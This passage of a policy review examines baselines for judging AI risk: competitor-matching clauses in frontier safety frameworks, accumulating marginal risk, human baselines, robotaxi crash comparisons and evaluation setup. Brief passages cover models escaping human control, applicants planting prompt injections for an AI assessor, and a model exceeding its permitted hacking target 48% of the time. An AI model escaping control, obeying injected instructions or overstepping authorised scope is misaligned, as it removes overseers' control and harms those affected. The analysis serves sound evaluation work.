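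Critics regard the rewrite as a retreat. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports Nathan Calvin's complaint, one of several, that Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it can't provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with a list of decisions that included delaying its Mythos model, and Mowshowitz agrees that these were costly. Anthropic (2026) also clarified in April, on the web page where it tracks changes to the policy, that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, but outsiders can't hold it to that as they could to a commitment.

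OpenAI's clause is narrower. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced the clause, and the post *Updating our Preparedness Framework* announced it. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with high or critical capability and without comparable safeguards. It may then adjust its own requirements only if it judges that doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer and share information to support its claim. The clause may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyber capability.

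### The argument for matching a less careful competitor

Suppose a company guards its model closely against biological misuse, and a competitor then releases a similar model with few safeguards. The argument that the company can relax its own safeguards without adding much risk needs five premises:

1. The competitor's model is at least as capable at the dangerous task.
2. Its safeguards really are weaker.
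3. People who would misuse a model know about it.
4. They can switch to it easily.
5. Using both models together helps them no more than using one.

If all five hold, anyone who wants dangerous help is already getting it from the competitor, and the company's safeguards protect nobody. OpenAI's clause relies on similar reasoning, but it requires OpenAI to remain more protective than the competitor.

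It is hard for a company to establish how capable a competitor's model is. Companies struggle to do this even with their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections while it was still working out whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. For a competitor's model, a company may have to rely on published test results, which can be incomplete, use different methods or exaggerate the model's capabilities. If the company overestimates the competitor's model, it will lower its own safeguards when it shouldn't. Companies have occasionally evaluated each other's models, which helps.

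Comparing safeguards may be harder still. Developers keep some of their protections secret for commercial or security reasons, and testing a product doesn't necessarily reveal all of them. Two companies can also achieve equivalent protection by different methods. Williams and colleagues add that companies appear to have no rigorous way of measuring how well their own safeguards work, which makes any judgement of equivalence unreliable. The companies do not explain in their frameworks how they would make these assessments, and commercial pressure favours concluding that a competitor has been less careful.

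Williams and colleagues question whether misusers would know about the more dangerous model. An attacker may simply use the most famous product. Switching is probably easy in most cases, but moving from a hosted chatbot to a downloadable model can take computing power and technical skill. In a hypothetical example, 60 of 100 would-be attackers use the company's well-known model, where strong safeguards hold their success rate to 1%. The other 40 use the competitor's model and succeed 5% of the time. The expected number of successes is 0.6 + 2, or 2.6. If the company lowers its safeguards to the competitor's level, all 100 attackers succeed 5% of the time. The expected number of successes nearly doubles to 5, even though the company's model is no more dangerous than its competitor's. The change would have made no difference only if all 100 had already been using the competitor's model.

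Williams and colleagues think the last premise is unlikely to hold. Two models rarely have the same strengths, so an attacker might plan with one and troubleshoot with the other. The company's relaxed model would then provide some additional help even to people who already use the competitor's model.

The argument also depends on the competitor's safeguards staying weak. Suppose the competitor planned to fix its model next month. If the first company has lowered its safeguards by then, the competitor has less reason to go ahead with the fix, because each company could now cite the other's weak safeguards as a reason not to improve its own.

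All of this concerns misuse, where one dangerous model can in principle substitute for another. Accidents, meaning harm from a model that behaves in unintended ways, do not work like that. Someone who receives bad medical advice from one chatbot isn't protected by the existence of another that also gives bad advice. Expected harm depends on how many people use each product:

expected harm = users × rate of harm per user

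Suppose the competitor has 10 million users and causes serious harm to 2 in a million of them each year, or 20 people. The careful company has 100 million users and harms 0.5 in a million, or 50 people. If it drops to the competitor's standard, it harms 200 people, and the total for both companies rises from 70 to 220. This increase doesn't depend on whether attackers know about the competitor's model. Williams and colleagues cite assisted suicide attempts and the mental health effects that some call "AI psychosis" as harms that could grow with exposure in this way.

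The argument that a new model adds little risk when similar models already exist looks weakest for loss of control. No attacker is choosing between products in this scenario, so a second model doesn't displace the first. If one poorly controlled model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding a second, independent model with the same chance raises the probability of at least one escape to 1.99%, almost double. The models might also increase each other's risk, for instance by exchanging code after an escape.

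### How small increases accumulate

Even if every company judged its own contribution correctly, the total could climb. Suppose that the yearly risk of some catastrophe starts at 1% and that each of ten releases multiplies it by 1.1. After n releases:

yearly risk = 1% × 1.1ⁿ

| Release | Yearly risk | Points added by this release | Points added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
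| 4 | 1.46% | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| 7 | 1.95% | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 2.59% | 0.24 | 1.59 |

A rule that approved any release adding less than 0.25 percentage points would approve all ten, even though together they would raise the yearly risk to about 2.6%. Over a decade, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 10% at a yearly risk of 1% and 23% at a yearly risk of 2.6%.

The way a company writes its limit affects which releases are blocked. The limit of 0.25 points would not block a release until the eleventh, which would add 0.26. A limit on the ratio, such as "no more than 10% worse than existing models", would never block any of them. A company could also get past either limit by splitting one release into two smaller ones. If the industry had instead agreed to a ceiling of 2% a year on the total, the eighth release would break it however small its own contribution. *Evaluating AI Providers'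 Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly recommends that each framework define the maximum risk the developer will accept, with a safety margin.

Small trials make the problem worse. The Boston trial was too small to reliably detect even a doubling, so a trial of that size would almost certainly miss a 10% increase. Ten companies could each run such a trial and honestly report finding no significant increase over existing models.

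The example is simplified. Nobody knows the real multipliers, and society may adapt between releases, for example by using the same models to find and fix security flaws. Some releases might reduce the total by drawing users away from a more dangerous product. Still, the arithmetic shows that the total can be large even when each of ten steps is small. Standards could also fall quickly under a rule that lets each company match the least careful one, because if one company lowered its safeguards, several others could follow at once.

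### The defence of marginal risk, and an objection

Despite these problems, Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general; they object to using competitors as the baseline. Absolute risk is very hard to estimate for catastrophes, which are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, but an evaluator can often measure the difference between two systems without knowing the total. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, make a similar point about organisations that want to replace an existing process with AI. These organisations often lack the correct answers needed to score either system, because outcomes arrive late, cost too much to collect or never become known. Comparing the two systems is then more practical than scoring each against the truth.

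A practical argument also favours post-AI baselines. If anyone can download a model that explains a dangerous procedure, another model's refusal to explain it may protect nobody, while still inconveniencing students and scientists who ask for good reasons. Safeguards also take time and money that a company might spend on something more useful. This argument is good when its premises are true, as they sometimes are for downloadable models.

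David Krueger, an AI researcher, objects to comparing with existing models at all. He imagines a laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The laboratory's conduct would be unacceptable even if another laboratory were equally careless. Williams and colleagues note that biosecurity experts do occasionally consider how much risk an activity adds to what already exists. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add little risk compared with work on a new pathogen. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, unlike most AI developers.

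Krueger also argues that marginal risk can't be very small when there are only three to ten leading developers. Each one's share should be roughly a third to a tenth of the total, and a third of an unacceptable risk of human extinction is still unacceptable. The reply is that large risks overlap. If each developer independently has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, then:

risk added by the nth developer = p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

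If p is 1%, three developers produce a total risk of 2.97%, and the third adds 0.98 percentage points, close to a third of the total. If p is 50%, the total is 87.5%, and the third developer adds 12.5 points, a seventh of the total. The overlap grows if the developers use similar technology, because the same hidden flaw would then affect all of them or none. Krueger accepts both corrections but replies that adding developers also increases competition, which encourages all of them to take more risks.

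These corrections weaken his estimate more than his conclusion. In the 50% case, the third developer can truthfully report that it adds only a small part of the total risk, while the world faces an 87.5% chance of disaster. Each developer would also have its own reason to stop in that case if the others did too. Measuring only the risk that one company adds takes the others' behaviour as given and ignores what the companies might agree to do together. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis by reference to "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but whether those risks are unavoidable is part of what is in dispute.

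Another reply to Krueger is that people at frontier AI companies do this work because they believe their involvement improves the odds of a good outcome, not merely because their own contribution to the danger is small. He answers that he is criticising marginal risk as an institutional standard, not anyone's personal motives. The distinction seems fair because, however good an employee's reasons may be, a policy also has to work when companies with worse reasons use it.

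Courts don't always accept "it would have happened anyway" either. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused his disease. Each mine's operator could argue that its precautions would not have prevented the disease, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all of them liable. Whether courts would treat AI developers the same way is an open question, but a company that recognises a risk and later weakens its safeguards would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

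### Rules that use an existing system as the baseline

European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB (short for the French for "globally at least as good"), which requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This looks like a post-AI baseline applied to trains, and it seems to show that regulators can accept a comparator that changes over time.

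Two differences limit the analogy. New railway equipment usually replaces old equipment, so if it is equally safe and traffic stays the same, the total risk doesn't rise. A new AI model often joins the existing ones, and people may keep using all of them. GAMAB also compares a system with the state of the art, which pushes standards up as technology improves, whereas a company that compares itself with its least careful competitor lets standards fall. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

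The European Union has accepted the comparison with existing models in one limited area. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI separates safety measures from security measures, which protect a model against theft and tampering. Under Commitment 6, a developer owes no security duties for a model that is less capable than at least one openly downloadable model. (The Code's rule on "similarly safe or safer" models is a separate matter.)

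The exemption satisfies most of the five premises better than the company clauses do. A thief has little reason to steal a model when a stronger one is free. Thieves can be expected to know about the public model, and the company doesn't have to guess at the safeguards on a model whose weights anyone can inspect. Downloaded copies are also permanent, so the comparison won't lapse because another company changes its mind. The comparison is weaker in that a model that is less capable overall could be better at one dangerous task, or useful alongside the downloadable one. Williams and colleagues think it less clear whether the Code or the EU's AI Act would allow a similar comparison for safety measures. The security exemption offers little support for one, because releasing a redundant model with poor safeguards can harm the people who use it, even if stealing that model would gain a thief almost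 nothing.

### Reporting both baselines

Alaga and Chen ask developers to state which baseline they use, be more open about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Developers could go further and report the change in risk against both baselines for every major release. The tenth developer in the accumulation example would then publish that its model added 0.24 points to the risk from existing models, and that risk had risen by 1.59 points since the fixed starting year. Reporting both would prevent it from presenting the smaller figure as the total increase.

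Anthropic has adopted part of this idea. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the company's new Risk Reports, due every three to six months, as assessing both overall risk and marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to that from models competitors have already released. Under version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic must analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards for each threat. It must also say when it considers a model's absolute risk significant, even if the marginal risk is small. If it finds the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how that affected its judgement, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If marginal risk is a major part of the justification, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust,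 a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

However, Anthropic itself decides whether the industry-wide risk is high, and so whether the extra requirements apply. Its policy also doesn't require a numerical comparison with a fixed year. To produce one, an evaluator could run a trial with three groups: one with web search, one with web search and existing models, and one with web search, existing models and the new model. A cheaper option is to repeat the tasks of an early trial with later models, though the tasks may become too easy and the participants more skilled.

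The two figures are most informative when they disagree. If a model adds a lot to what existing models can do, the developer has reason to withhold it or strengthen its safeguards, whatever the long-term trend. If it adds little even to the technology of 2023, neither baseline gives a reason for alarm. The decision is harder when a model adds little to what its competitors can do, but all of them together have raised the risk far above the 2023 level. Releasing that model would still add to the risk, even though withholding it might make almost no difference. No single developer can bring the total risk down, so the figure for the total is most useful to a regulator or another body that can set limits for all developers.

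## Comparing with human performance and existing processes

For many AI products, the obvious comparison is with the people who do the job now. Evaluators can make this comparison in two ways, which are easy to confuse. They can give people the same test items as the AI system and compare the scores. The score of these human performers is called a human baseline. Evaluators can also compare the system with the existing process, which is everything an organisation now does to do the job, including second opinions and later corrections.

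An AI system can outperform a person working alone but do worse than the process it would replace. Suppose radiologists working alone miss 10% of the fractures in a test set and an AI system misses 5%. If a hospital has two radiologists read every image, and their mistakes are independent, both miss the same fracture only 1% of the time. Replacing the pair with the AI system would then lead to five times as many missed fractures. In practice, two radiologists tend to find the same images difficult, so the real gap would be smaller.

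### People taking the same test

"Human-level performance" means little unless the evaluator specifies which humans. Members of the public, students and specialists get very different scores on a chemistry test. Their scores also depend on whether they practised, how long they had, which tools they could use (including AI), and whether they were paid enough to try hard. Poorly paid participants who rush through 200 questions in an evening set a baseline that is easy to beat.

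The number of participants matters too. If ten participants average 60% with a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% confidence interval for the average of the wider group they represent runs from roughly 46% to 74%. A model that scores 70% has beaten the ten participants' average but may not have beaten the wider group's.

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, drew up a checklist from research on measurement and AI evaluation and used it to review 115 human baselines. They concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support firm claims that a model outperforms people. Few studies justified their number of participants with a statistical calculation, for instance. The checklist follows a baseline from start to finish:

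- Design: give people and models the same items, and try out the test before the main study.
- Recruitment: define the population the participants stand for, and justify how many take part.
- Execution: keep instructions, tools and effort comparable.
- Analysis: score both sides in the same way and report the uncertainty.
- Documentation: publish enough about the participants and materials for others to check or repeat the work.

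Comparable conditions are hard to define for a person and an AI model. A model can read a long manual in seconds, so giving each of them ten minutes isn't obviously fair, and neither is giving them the same budget in dollars. An evaluator can at least report the time and cost for each and let readers judge whether the comparison is fair.

How human results are summarized can matter as much as which people are tested. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation released in 2025. Its test-takers averaged 60%, but each task was solved by at least two of them, so the group scored 100%. A model that scored 80% would be 20 points above the average test-taker and 20 points below the group.

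A group score also rises with the number of people who try. Suppose each person has a 60% chance of solving any task, independently of the others. The chance that at least two people solve a task is then 36% if two try it, 91% if five try it and 99.8% if ten try it. The 100% figure shows that people can solve the puzzles, which is what the designers wanted to establish, but it doesn't measure any individual's performance. A fair comparison with the group would also give the model many attempts and count a task as solved if at least two succeeded.

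Some measures use human performance as their scale. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person takes. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. If METR estimates 16 hours for a task that people could do in 8, a model that completes it gets credit for twice the length. Errors in both directions would partly cancel out across many tasks, but consistently overestimating long tasks would inflate the horizons of the models that can complete them.

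Measured completion times also depend on the choice of whom to time and how to count unfinished attempts. A programmer who knows a piece of software may need an hour to fix a fault that would take an equally skilled newcomer a day. If three people finish a task in four hours each and two abandon it after ten, the average among those who finished is four hours, which understates how hard the task is.

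### Replacing a process when nobody has the answers

Test designers usually know the right answers, but organisations often don't, because outcomes can be late, expensive to establish or unknowable. Chen and colleagues add that some organisations could easily check how often their reviewers are wrong but prefer not to. Their MARIA framework is meant for cases where the right answers aren't known, and compares an AI system with the process it would replace.

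MARIA compares the two systems on up to three dimensions, without using an answer key. Predictability is how stable a system's outputs are when the evaluator repeats a case, rewords it or changes the order of its parts. Capability includes benchmark scores, agreement with human reviewers, speed and cost. Interaction dominance is how well a system does in games against the other, such as a contest in which each tries to change the other's beliefs. One system ranks above the other overall only if it is no worse on any chosen dimension and better on at least one. If the results conflict, the evaluator declares the systems incomparable and names the tests that might show which is better.

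Chen and colleagues tried part of this on an organisation that assesses written applications. Two people independently score each application from 1 to 5 on several criteria, and the organisation calculates a weighted total for each assessor. If the totals differ by more than a set amount, such as one point, a third person resolves the difference. The proposal was to replace one of the two assessors with a language model that follows the same criteria.

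The model gave stable scores when it assessed the same application ten times, though rewording affected its scores slightly more than it affected people's. It agreed with human assessors less often than they agreed with each other, which changed how often the third assessor had to step in. Some scores shifted in a way that might favour large suppliers. Reviews became faster, but applicants could now try prompt injection (hiding instructions to the AI in a document). Chen and colleagues give no numbers for these results, so readers can't tell whether any of the differences were big enough to matter. They also assume that the AI brings no new kind of risk large enough to overwhelm existing safeguards, but prompt injection might be such a risk.

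Lee and colleagues, four of whom also worked on MARIA, illustrate their approach to safety cases with an AI system that helps a government assess tenders. A safety case is a structured argument, made up of claims, arguments and evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The claim could be that one assessor working with the AI is no riskier than two human assessors. The argument would be that the two-person process is acceptable and the new one is no worse. The evidence could include agreement rates, the number of third reviews and attempts at prompt injection. Lee and colleagues accept that arguing "no worse than baseline" is weaker than traditional engineering reasoning, because it relies on statistical inference rather than deduction from a specification.

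It also depends on the old process being good enough. Chen and colleagues state this as an assumption and acknowledge that organisations usually accept an existing process because it hasn't failed badly or because nobody has a better one. If the assumption is wrong, the measurements can mislead. Suppose two human assessors always agree, making the right decision on 80% of tenders and the same wrong decision on the other 20% because both favour well-known firms. An AI system that was always right would agree with them on only 80% of tenders, trigger more third reviews and look like the less reliable assessor. Consistency doesn't show that decisions are right either, since a system that always gives the longest document the highest score is perfectly consistent.

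An organisation can reduce this problem by paying experts to establish the right answer for a sample of cases. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping such checks for critical or high-risk cases where the human and the AI disagree. This saves money but can't reveal cases where both make the same mistake. Checking a random sample of the cases on which they agree would help to catch those.

If the sample shows that the old process was poor, "no worse than before" is a weak reason to adopt the new system and no reason to keep the old one. The organisation then needs a minimum standard that doesn't depend on either process. It should also consider a third comparator, the old process with its obvious faults fixed. In the example, hiding bidders' names might remove most of the favouritism without any AI.

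### Matching robotaxis with human drivers

Automated driving is easier to evaluate than tender assessment because crashes are observable, but it is still easy to make mistakes when comparing crash rates. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities.

The most recent peer-reviewed comparison in this literature, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. It matched human drivers to Waymo's cars by vehicle type, road type and location. Waymo had significantly fewer crashes involving any reported injury, an airbag deployment or a suspected serious injury. At intersections, its rate of injury crashes with other vehicles was 96% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%. None of the eleven crash types was significantly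 more common for Waymo. The study's lead author works for Waymo. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo reported 170.7 million miles by December 2025, three times the distance in the study.

In 2025, Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues published the RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation), a shared standard for this kind of work. Studies that follow it count the same kind of crash for automated vehicles and human drivers, match crashes with the miles in which they could have happened, and account for geography, road type and operating conditions. Researchers from Waymo and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, helped write it, so the main studies and the standard for judging them share several authors.

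Differing crash definitions cause the most trouble when comparing automated vehicles with human drivers. Until June 2025, a federal order required companies to report almost any physical contact involving an automated vehicle, while human drivers in most states need to tell the police only about crashes that cause injuries or damage above roughly $1,000. Companies also risk penalties if they fail to report, whereas many human drivers don't report even the crashes they should. About half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

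Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) dealt with this in *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS preprint submitted to a journal in July 2026. They read the companies' descriptions of each incident. After removing duplicates, incidents off public roads and cases where a human was driving, they had 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024. For each one, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 (22%), of which 64 involved Waymo cars in driverless operation.

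Those 64 crashes over about 50 million miles give a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same cities and years had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Of the 736 crashes in the raw reports, 372 involved driverless Waymo cars. Using that count would give a rate of 7.4 per million miles and make Waymo look nearly twice as crash-prone as human drivers.

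The result therefore depends on the researchers' judgement, but they would have to be badly wrong to reverse it. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 reportable crashes. To reach that number, Teoh and colleagues would have to have missed 139 reportable crashes among the 308 they judged too minor. Their own check suggests a smaller error. The reports mention police involvement in 16% of the crashes they coded as not reportable, 42% of the "maybe" group and 68% of the "yes" group. That amounts to about 180 crashes with police involvement, slightly more than the 159 they counted, although Teoh and colleagues take the percentages as a sign that their count was cautious. If the same percentages hold for driverless Waymo cars, using police involvement as the test would make Waymo's rate about 59% lower than the human rate instead of 68%.

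Adjusting for location barely changes the overall figure. Waymo drove mostly in Phoenix, while the human total includes a lot of driving in Los Angeles, but weighting each city's human crash rate by Waymo's mileage there changes the reduction only from 68% to 67%. Results vary more between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. Part of that difference may come from the law, because Arizona's threshold for reporting damage was $300 and California's was $1,000. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, but Waymo had only two crashes there, and with one fewer its rate would have been about half the human rate.

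Within each city, the match is looser. The human figures for San Francisco cover the whole urban area, including Oakland, but Waymo drove mainly in the city itself. Waymo's own benchmark for crashes with serious injuries is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix, so human crash rates can vary a lot with how an area is defined and which crashes count. Teoh and colleagues excluded motorways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time, but couldn't match speed limits or time of day. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Waymo may drive more on slow streets, but nobody outside the company has the mileage data to check.

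*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared robotaxis in San Francisco with human-driven Uber and other ride-hail trips. These are a closer match than all motorists because they also carry passengers around the same city. Cruise, a Waymo competitor that has since stopped operating driverless cars, had a higher crash rate than Waymo. Driverless cars, like language models, therefore should not be treated as a single intervention.

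### Severity and empty cars

Counting only serious crashes avoids many of the reporting problems, because people rarely hide a crash that sets off an airbag. But it introduces other problems, such as how to account for robotaxis that travel empty. In Teoh and colleagues' study, Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than the human rate, partly because robotaxis often have nobody inside to get hurt. The Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes.

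*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint on automated driving systems (ADS), estimated the size of this effect using crashes of driverless cars from several companies. Someone was injured in 28% of their more severe crashes, compared with 66% of similar crashes involving human drivers. Among robotaxis with people inside, the share was 44%, so occupancy accounted for about 42% of the gap. An evaluator who wants to know how well the software drives should adjust for this by comparing occupied cars, while a city that wants fewer injuries can reasonably count an empty car as a benefit.

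Towing is a worse measure of severity. In 791 crashes in Jang's data, only the automated vehicle needed a tow, and in 159 the other party's vehicle needed one. Automated cars were usually stationary when something hit them, so they should have suffered less damage. But companies tow any car that can't resume driving itself, even after a minor knock. When Jang counted every crash with a towed vehicle as serious, reversing crashes appeared to make up ten times as large a share of robotaxi crashes as of human ones. When he ignored tows of the automated vehicle itself, no serious reversing crashes remained.

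The worst outcomes are too rare to compare. Waymo had no fatal crashes during the 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same places were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, a rate that would give Waymo about 1.1 over its distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would therefore have had a one-in-three chance of recording none.

### How operational data mislead

Crash reports are meant to help regulators find defects, and researchers only later used them for comparison. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that this kind of reuse is a common way for evaluations of deployed AI to go wrong. They propose an "evaluation contract", a written statement of the assumptions that connect the data to the claim. It covers five possible mismatches, shown here with driving examples.

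| Mismatch | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The event counted is not the ability claimed | Treating fewer human takeovers as proof of safer driving |
| Exposure | The two sides had different opportunities to fail | Comparing crash totals without mileage |
| Domain | The claim goes beyond the conditions observed | Applying results from city streets to motorways |
| Capture | The two sides record different events | Comparing every robotaxi scrape with police-reported crashes |
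| Governance | An interested party controls the data or the comparison | Relying on mileage that only the operator can verify |

California's disengagement reports record each time an automated test car stops driving itself or its human driver takes over. They show how several mismatches can occur together. A company that tests on quiet suburban roads will report fewer disengagements than one that tests in a crowded city centre, even if its software is worse. A company could also improve its figures by telling its drivers to wait longer before they intervene, which would make testing more dangerous. California's motor vehicle department describes the reports as records of each company's activity, not as comparisons between companies, but people can easily read the figures as a ranking.

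Crash rates per vehicle mile can mislead even when the mileage is right. People take a taxi to complete a trip, but a robotaxi also drives some miles empty on its way to the next passenger. Waymo doesn't publish its mileage by occupancy. If 48% of its miles were empty, the same as the share of its crashes that happened without a passenger, dividing all its crashes by only its miles with a passenger would give about 2.5 crashes per million miles. That is 39% below the human rate per vehicle mile, instead of 68% below it. Human taxi drivers also drive some miles without passengers, so the fairest comparison would adjust their rate the same way.

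The governance mismatch is the hardest to fix, because the organisation with the best data usually has the most to gain from a good result. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily and its competitors don't, so neither IIHS nor anyone else can calculate comparable rates for them. Companies also write the crash descriptions that Teoh and colleagues had to interpret. When Jang used a language model to classify these descriptions, he found signs that the wording matters. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other party, but the model, given only the company's description, classified seven of them that way.

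Lin and colleagues accept operators' involvement, since a serious comparison is often impossible without their data. They recommend transparency, outside audits and controlled access for independent researchers. They also want developers to decide before deployment which claims they will later need to support, because nobody can recover mileage or crash details that a company never recorded. However, their contract is a conceptual proposal and doesn't specify how close a match has to be. An evaluator who fills in every row honestly must still decide whether the whole San Francisco area is an acceptable substitute for the streets Waymo uses.

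### When human drivers are a low standard

The human benchmark includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so Teoh and colleagues caution that crashing less often than people doesn't make a driverless car "safe". They distinguish how people actually drive from how well a person could drive, which is similar to distinguishing the average test-taker from the best.

Evaluators can use a stricter comparator than the average driver. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* describes a study of insurance claims that compared Waymo with all drivers and with drivers of the newest cars. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than all drivers, and 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. These figures imply that drivers of the newest cars had about 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than drivers in general, so the second benchmark was noticeably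 stricter, but Waymo's advantage hardly changed. On Teoh and colleagues' numbers, a group of careful human drivers would need a crash rate 68% below average to match Waymo's. Some drivers may achieve that, but robotaxis would mostly replace other drivers.

Poor human performance can also be a reason to accept an imperfect machine. Jonathan Adkins heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road safety officials. In the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he complains that people have expected automated vehicles to be flawless while accepting a deadly human record. If the alternative to a robotaxi is an average driver, waiting for a flawless robotaxi means more deaths. This argument works best for deciding whether to allow a service at all. It is a weak defense for a company that knows how to prevent a particular kind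 of crash but doesn't do so.

It also assumes that each robotaxi mile replaces a mile driven by a person. Teoh and colleagues point out that robotaxis could reduce or reverse the benefit by adding traffic. With a crash rate 68% lower, a fleet that drove three times as many miles as the cars it replaced would have 96% as many crashes as those cars (3 × 0.32 = 0.96). Besides the crash rate per mile, a city deciding whether to admit the fleet needs to know how many miles it will drive and which car, bus or walking trips those miles will replace.

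## How the tested system is set up

People who evaluate a language model have to choose its setup every time. They can have the model answer a question in a single response, or let it work for hours with a web browser and a place to run code, and the two scores may differ by tens of percentage points. Researchers who counted Waymo's crashes didn't have to choose the cars' sensors first, because the company had already built the cars and put them on the road.

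### The parts of a configuration

An evaluator has eight main settings to choose:

- Model version: developers sell larger and smaller models under similar names, and a result for the small one usually understates what the large one can do.
- Prompt: good instructions help a model plan its work, while badly judged ones can distort its answers. A model that keeps being warned about bias may refuse to draw conclusions that the text supports.
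- Answer format: in a multiple-choice test, a model can recognise the right answer or rule out the wrong ones. In an open-ended test it has to produce the answer itself, and someone has to judge it.
- Scaffold: this software can let a model check and correct its work, but it can also lose information between steps.
- Tools: a model without a browser or a calculator may fail a task that it could otherwise do.
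- Computing budget: evaluators usually set this in tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Long tasks fail when the tokens run out.
- Number of attempts: more attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds.
- Safeguards: refusals and filters lower scores on dangerous tasks, and sometimes on harmless tasks that look dangerous.

The right number of attempts depends on who will use the system. If a model succeeds at a break-in one time in ten and its attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting in at least once. By contrast, if an airline wants five customers in a row served correctly, a system that handles each customer correctly 90% of the time will succeed only 59% of the time.

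Evaluators can rarely tell from a score alone which setting caused a failure. For *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues read hundreds of logs from tests of agents (AI systems that plan and act over many steps) and collected findings from other evaluators. In some benchmarks, errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failed tasks, and adding a missing tool often improved results by more than 10%. Some tests also counted refusals as failures, although a model that refuses a task may be able to do it.

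### What a model could do and what users will receive

Evaluators choose these settings with one of two aims. The first is to estimate the most a model could do for a skilled user. This requires elicitation, which means bringing out the model's full capability with careful prompts, suitable tools, a large budget, repeated attempts and no safeguards. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would have.

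The second aim is to describe the product that users will receive. To do this, the evaluator leaves the prompt, tools, usage limits and filters as the developer ships them, even if they make the model perform worse.

In an invented example, a model solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks with a large budget and no safeguards, while the released product solves 8%. The 40% figure greatly overstates the help an ordinary customer would get, and the 8% figure understates what an attacker could do after getting round the filters or stealing the model. The safeguards don't account for the whole 32-point difference, because the product also has a smaller budget. If a third test with the small budget and no safeguards gives 20%, then cutting the budget removed 20 points and adding the safeguards removed another 12.

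Weak elicitation makes a dangerous model look safe, and generous settings make a product look more useful than buyers will find it. AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with the company's cyber classifiers switched off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. The results therefore don't describe the product customers received.

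A comparison between two models also depends on how each was set up. OpenAI's launch page for Astra reports a test of whether a model goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and Astra never did. The comparison shows an improvement in the model only if Astra also ran without those safeguards.

Whether a setting is a flaw depends on the claim being tested. Kirgis and colleagues point out that in a test of a model's general ability to carry out cyberattacks, a token limit that stops the model early makes the score wrong. If the claim is about one model with one scaffold and one budget, the score may be right, but it is uncertain whether it holds under other limits.

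### European rules and British practice

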